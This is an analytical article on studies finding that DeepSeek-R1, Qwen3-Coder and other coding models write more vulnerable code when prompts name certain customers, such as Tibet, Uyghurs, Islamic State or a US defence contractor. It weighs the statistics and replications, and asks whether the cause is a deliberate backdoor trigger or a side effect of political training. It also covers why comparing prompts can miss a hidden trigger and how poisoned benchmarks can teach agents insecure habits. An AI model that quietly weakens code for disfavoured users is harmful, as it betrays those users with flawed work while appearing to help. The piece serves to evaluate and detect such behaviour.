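For tests published in November 2025, CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as cryptography and database access, and gave them to a DeepSeek model. The instructions told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and most versions added a phrase about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The model did every task five times with each of the 121 versions, producing 30,250 outputs. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model directly, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the results.

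Another AI scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 outputs that a person also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Mistakes that were equally common in every condition would only make a real difference harder to detect, but if the AI rated code as more vulnerable because it mentioned Tibet, the scores would show a difference that didn't exist.

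DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the instructions didn't say who the code was for, and in 27.2% when they said it was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%".

In a follow-up, the company asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur community. The application had a sign-up form and a user management panel, but it didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Every repeat of the request produced an application with severe flaws. The control, a website for a football fan club, had much milder flaws.

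CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but it suspects a side effect of training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. This association might then make the model behave badly in general, including when it writes code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on one narrow thing has unintended harmful effects elsewhere.

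CrowdStrike sells security software and advertises it below the study, so it benefits if customers worry about AI-written code. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the study's numbers, but it doesn't justify dismissing them.

### How much the numbers can bear

CrowdStrike calls several of the differences statistically significant but doesn't give the test it used or how it allowed for the number of comparisons. The published counts are enough for a rough check. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting a real difference. For two rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of independent outputs needed in each condition is about

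*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

For 19% and 27.2%, this gives about 410 outputs per version of the instructions. Each version had only 250 (50 × 5), which lowers the power to about 59%.

The Tibet result is statistically significant at the 5% level if the baseline also had 250 outputs. In that case, about 48 programs would have been vulnerable at baseline and 68 with the Tibet prompt, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. But the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 percentage points.

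The 250 outputs also came from only 50 tasks, each run five times. The gap is about 20 programs, so four tasks that went wrong in all five repeats for Tibet, and in none at baseline, would account for it. Both conditions used the same tasks, so the gap can't be due to one condition having harder tasks, but the result may not hold for other tasks.

Testing 121 configurations makes the 3% much weaker evidence. If none of the added phrases had an effect, 120 comparisons with the baseline at the 5% level would still produce about six "significant" results. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05 ÷ 120, or about 0.04%. The Tibet result does not come close to meeting that threshold. A study would need about 1,000 outputs per condition to detect such a gap reliably.

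The comparison has another problem, because the Tibet prompt changed the type of customer as well as the place. *The Washington Post* had reported on CrowdStrike's tests in September 2025, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems. That figure may come from a different run, but if it is from the same one, Tibet itself accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 points. The same report gives 42.1% for systems meant for the militant group Islamic State.

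| Rates compared | Outputs needed per condition for a single test | Outputs needed when testing 120 phrases |
|---|---|---|
| No customer (19%) and control system in Tibet (27.2%) | 410 | 1,000 |
| Control system (22.8%) and control system in Tibet (27.2%) | 1,520 | 3,700 |
| Control system (22.8%) and control system for Islamic State (42.1%) | 90 | 220 |

Only the Islamic State gap is large enough to detect with 250 outputs under the stricter threshold, and the model refused 61% of the Islamic State requests. If the refusals were spread evenly, about 100 programs were left.

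However, the correction is too strict in one respect, because it treats the 120 phrases as unrelated when many of them test the same idea. CrowdStrike's list is consistent with 12 types of customer combined with nine places or groups (counting "none" as an option in each), plus 13 named organisations (12 × 9 + 13 = 121). Tibet would then appear in 12 configurations, with 3,000 outputs altogether. Comparing these with outputs for the same 12 types of customer and no place could detect a gap of about 3 points.

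Agreement among the 12 comparisons would also be evidence against chance. If Tibet made no difference, each comparison would be equally likely to go either way, and all 12 would come out worse for Tibet only once in 4,096 times. Each prompt should be compared with its own counterpart, because a single baseline that happened to be unusually secure would make all 120 others look bad. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the spiritual movement Falun Gong each led to significantly less secure code, which is more convincing than one result out of 121. The combined rates would remove most of the doubt about chance, but the company did not publish them.

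### Replications and newer models

One attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes several approaches that found nothing. In the one closest to the original, gersonkroiz compared two of the triggers with a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference. gersonkroiz warns that the replication may be at fault, since CrowdStrike left out many details and the replicators had no security background.

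This replication is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 outputs per condition, a real increase from 19% to 27.2% would reach statistical significance only about 28% of the time. The replicators' judge also rated about 85% of the baseline code as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. A commenter who read the outputs agreed that the code was very insecure. The two teams tested the same model but got baselines of 19% and about 85%, presumably because they used different tasks and different definitions of vulnerable code. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

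In May 2026, the consulting company Booz Allen tested whether five newer models wrote more vulnerable code for a US government customer than for a neutral one (*What's in America's Code?*, 2026). For the government customer, the vulnerability score rose by 130% with Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% with MiniMax M2.5 and 5% with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It stayed flat with Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% with Claude Opus 4.6.

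The 130% is hard to interpret. Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs with eight tasks and 27 customer descriptions, but because of refusals it scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 per model, or seven or eight per description if the scored runs were spread evenly. The published results give no margins of error. The technical appendix also says every Chinese model refused the politically sensitive tasks "in all cases", but its chart gives DeepSeek an average refusal rate of 8%.

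Experts disagreed about the study in Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought the prompts were unnatural and the evidence was not enough to support claims about the cause or about Chinese models as a class. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought the difference was probably not large in practice. He also pointed out that an agent may learn who its customer is without being told, for example from a licence notice at the top of a file. This weakens the objection that nobody would identify the customer in a prompt.

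In October, Hirundo ran a narrower test of Qwen3-Coder that avoided some of these problems. Luria reports that the model built the same web service, which stores users' secrets, 190 times for each of several customers. Hirundo then ran the applications and attacked them, rather than asking an AI to judge the code. Antipov (2026) reports in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* that at least one attack worked on 70% of the applications built for a US defence contractor and 59% of those built for a Chinese one.

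If the model treated both contractors alike, chance would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. That is similar to the Tibet result, and the company again made several comparisons. A working attack is much better evidence than a judge's score, but one task can't show how the model codes in general.

Hirundo reports that the gaps disappeared after it removed the political alignment from the model's weights to make a modified version, which it markets. Changing the suspected cause is a better test than changing the prompt alone. But the edit might have altered something else that affects security, and with 190 applications per customer, a smaller gap could go unnoticed.

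### What the pattern says about intent

If the gaps are real, they would rule out pure accident, because random mistakes don't depend on the customer. But we still couldn't tell a deliberate trigger from an unintended bias, since both make the code worse when certain words appear.

In September 2025, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers and other experts gave three possible explanations for the flawed code, according to Slashdot. The model might be sabotaging work under government directives, its training data might contain worse code from places such as Tibet, or it might have inferred on its own that a rebellious region should get flawed code. The think tank FDD (2025) treated CrowdStrike's study as evidence of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage", which goes well beyond a measurement of insecure code.

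Several details fit a side effect better than a plan. By far the largest reported gap was for Islamic State, which governments almost everywhere oppose. A model that had learned to associate the name with harm would show this gap, whereas a government targeting its own enemies would have little reason to target this group most. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, a payment program for a bank in Tibet was insecure and also wasn't valid code. A competent saboteur would want the program to run, because otherwise the customer would rewrite it.

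The results for American customers don't fit a single plan either. DeepSeek wrote its most secure code in the 2025 tests for American clients, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, but Booz Allen and Hirundo found that Qwen3-Coder treated American clients worse. The developers could have had different aims, but a simpler explanation is that the models' training had different side effects.

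The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence, though it may be incomplete. In the examples that CrowdStrike and Booz Allen quote, the models call a subject sensitive, cite a rule, or decide to refuse. MiniMax wrote that its instructions disallowed military work, then produced the code anyway, with six references to packages that did not exist. None of the quoted reasoning contains a plan to weaken a program.

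Booz Allen says it has no proof of intentional flaws and saw no backdoors, but Luria describes its results and CrowdStrike's as "early evidence of backdoors". Heim considers it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers deliberately built in these triggers. Heim and CrowdStrike both suspect a side effect of political training. That is probably the best explanation of the gaps that turn out to be real, but it is still an inference, which someone with access to the developers' training data and records could test.

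### What comparing prompts misses

Comparing prompts can find only triggers that somebody tries. A deliberate trigger might be a single company's name, a date, or an unusual combination of files. If the trigger were one of a million equally likely phrases, trying 121 of them would give about a one in 8,000 chance of finding it. Finding no trigger is therefore only weak evidence that a well-chosen one doesn't exist.

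A company has an easier job, because it doesn't need to know how a model treats everyone else. It can give the agent the company's tasks both with its real name, licence notices and project files and with neutral substitutes, then compare the flaws in the code. This would still miss a trigger that depends on something in the future, such as a date or a later version of the product. If the gaps between the two versions are as small as those reported so far, the company would also need hundreds of outputs for each version.

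This method cannot detect a weakness that appears in every condition. If a model wrote vulnerable code 60% of the time for everyone, the comparisons would show no difference. High rates of vulnerable code are common. In *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026), each of eight leading models wrote vulnerable code in more than 56% of realistic cases, and the average was highest, at 66%, when the requirements were ambiguous. In the Checkmarx-funded study reported by Lagonsin, four models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to elicit.

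To find a weakness like this, researchers have to compare different models, as VIBench did by using unaffiliated models as controls. The comparison fails if all the models learned the same bad habit from the same public code. A habit can also have a malicious source. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that contaminated benchmarks can sometimes teach self-modifying coding agents insecure habits, which often persist through later training on clean benchmarks.

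### Does intent matter?

Intent makes no difference to the repair, since Debian's users needed new keys whether the cause was a mistake or a spy. Intent doesn't have to matter for choosing a model either. A company can drop Qwen3-Coder because its code is too weak, without accusing Alibaba of anything, but then it should apply the same standard to every model. Booz Allen wants the US government to block Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure use. Help Net Security points out in *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, including the American one, and that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services. A ban based on country of origin needs some other argument, such as what a developer might do later under government pressure.

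Blame depends on intent. Calling a side effect sabotage falsely accuses people, who will reasonably stop cooperating with the accuser. Treating real sabotage as a side effect leaves the saboteur in place to try again with a trigger nobody has tested.

The cause also determines how widely reviewers need to look for more harm. Reviewers who find a bias against certain customers can start with the code written for those customers, but if they suspect sabotage they have to recheck everything the author wrote, as the Linux maintainers did with the University of Minnesota's patches. Debian had no reason to distrust its maintainer, who kept contributing and years later joined OpenSSL's development team.
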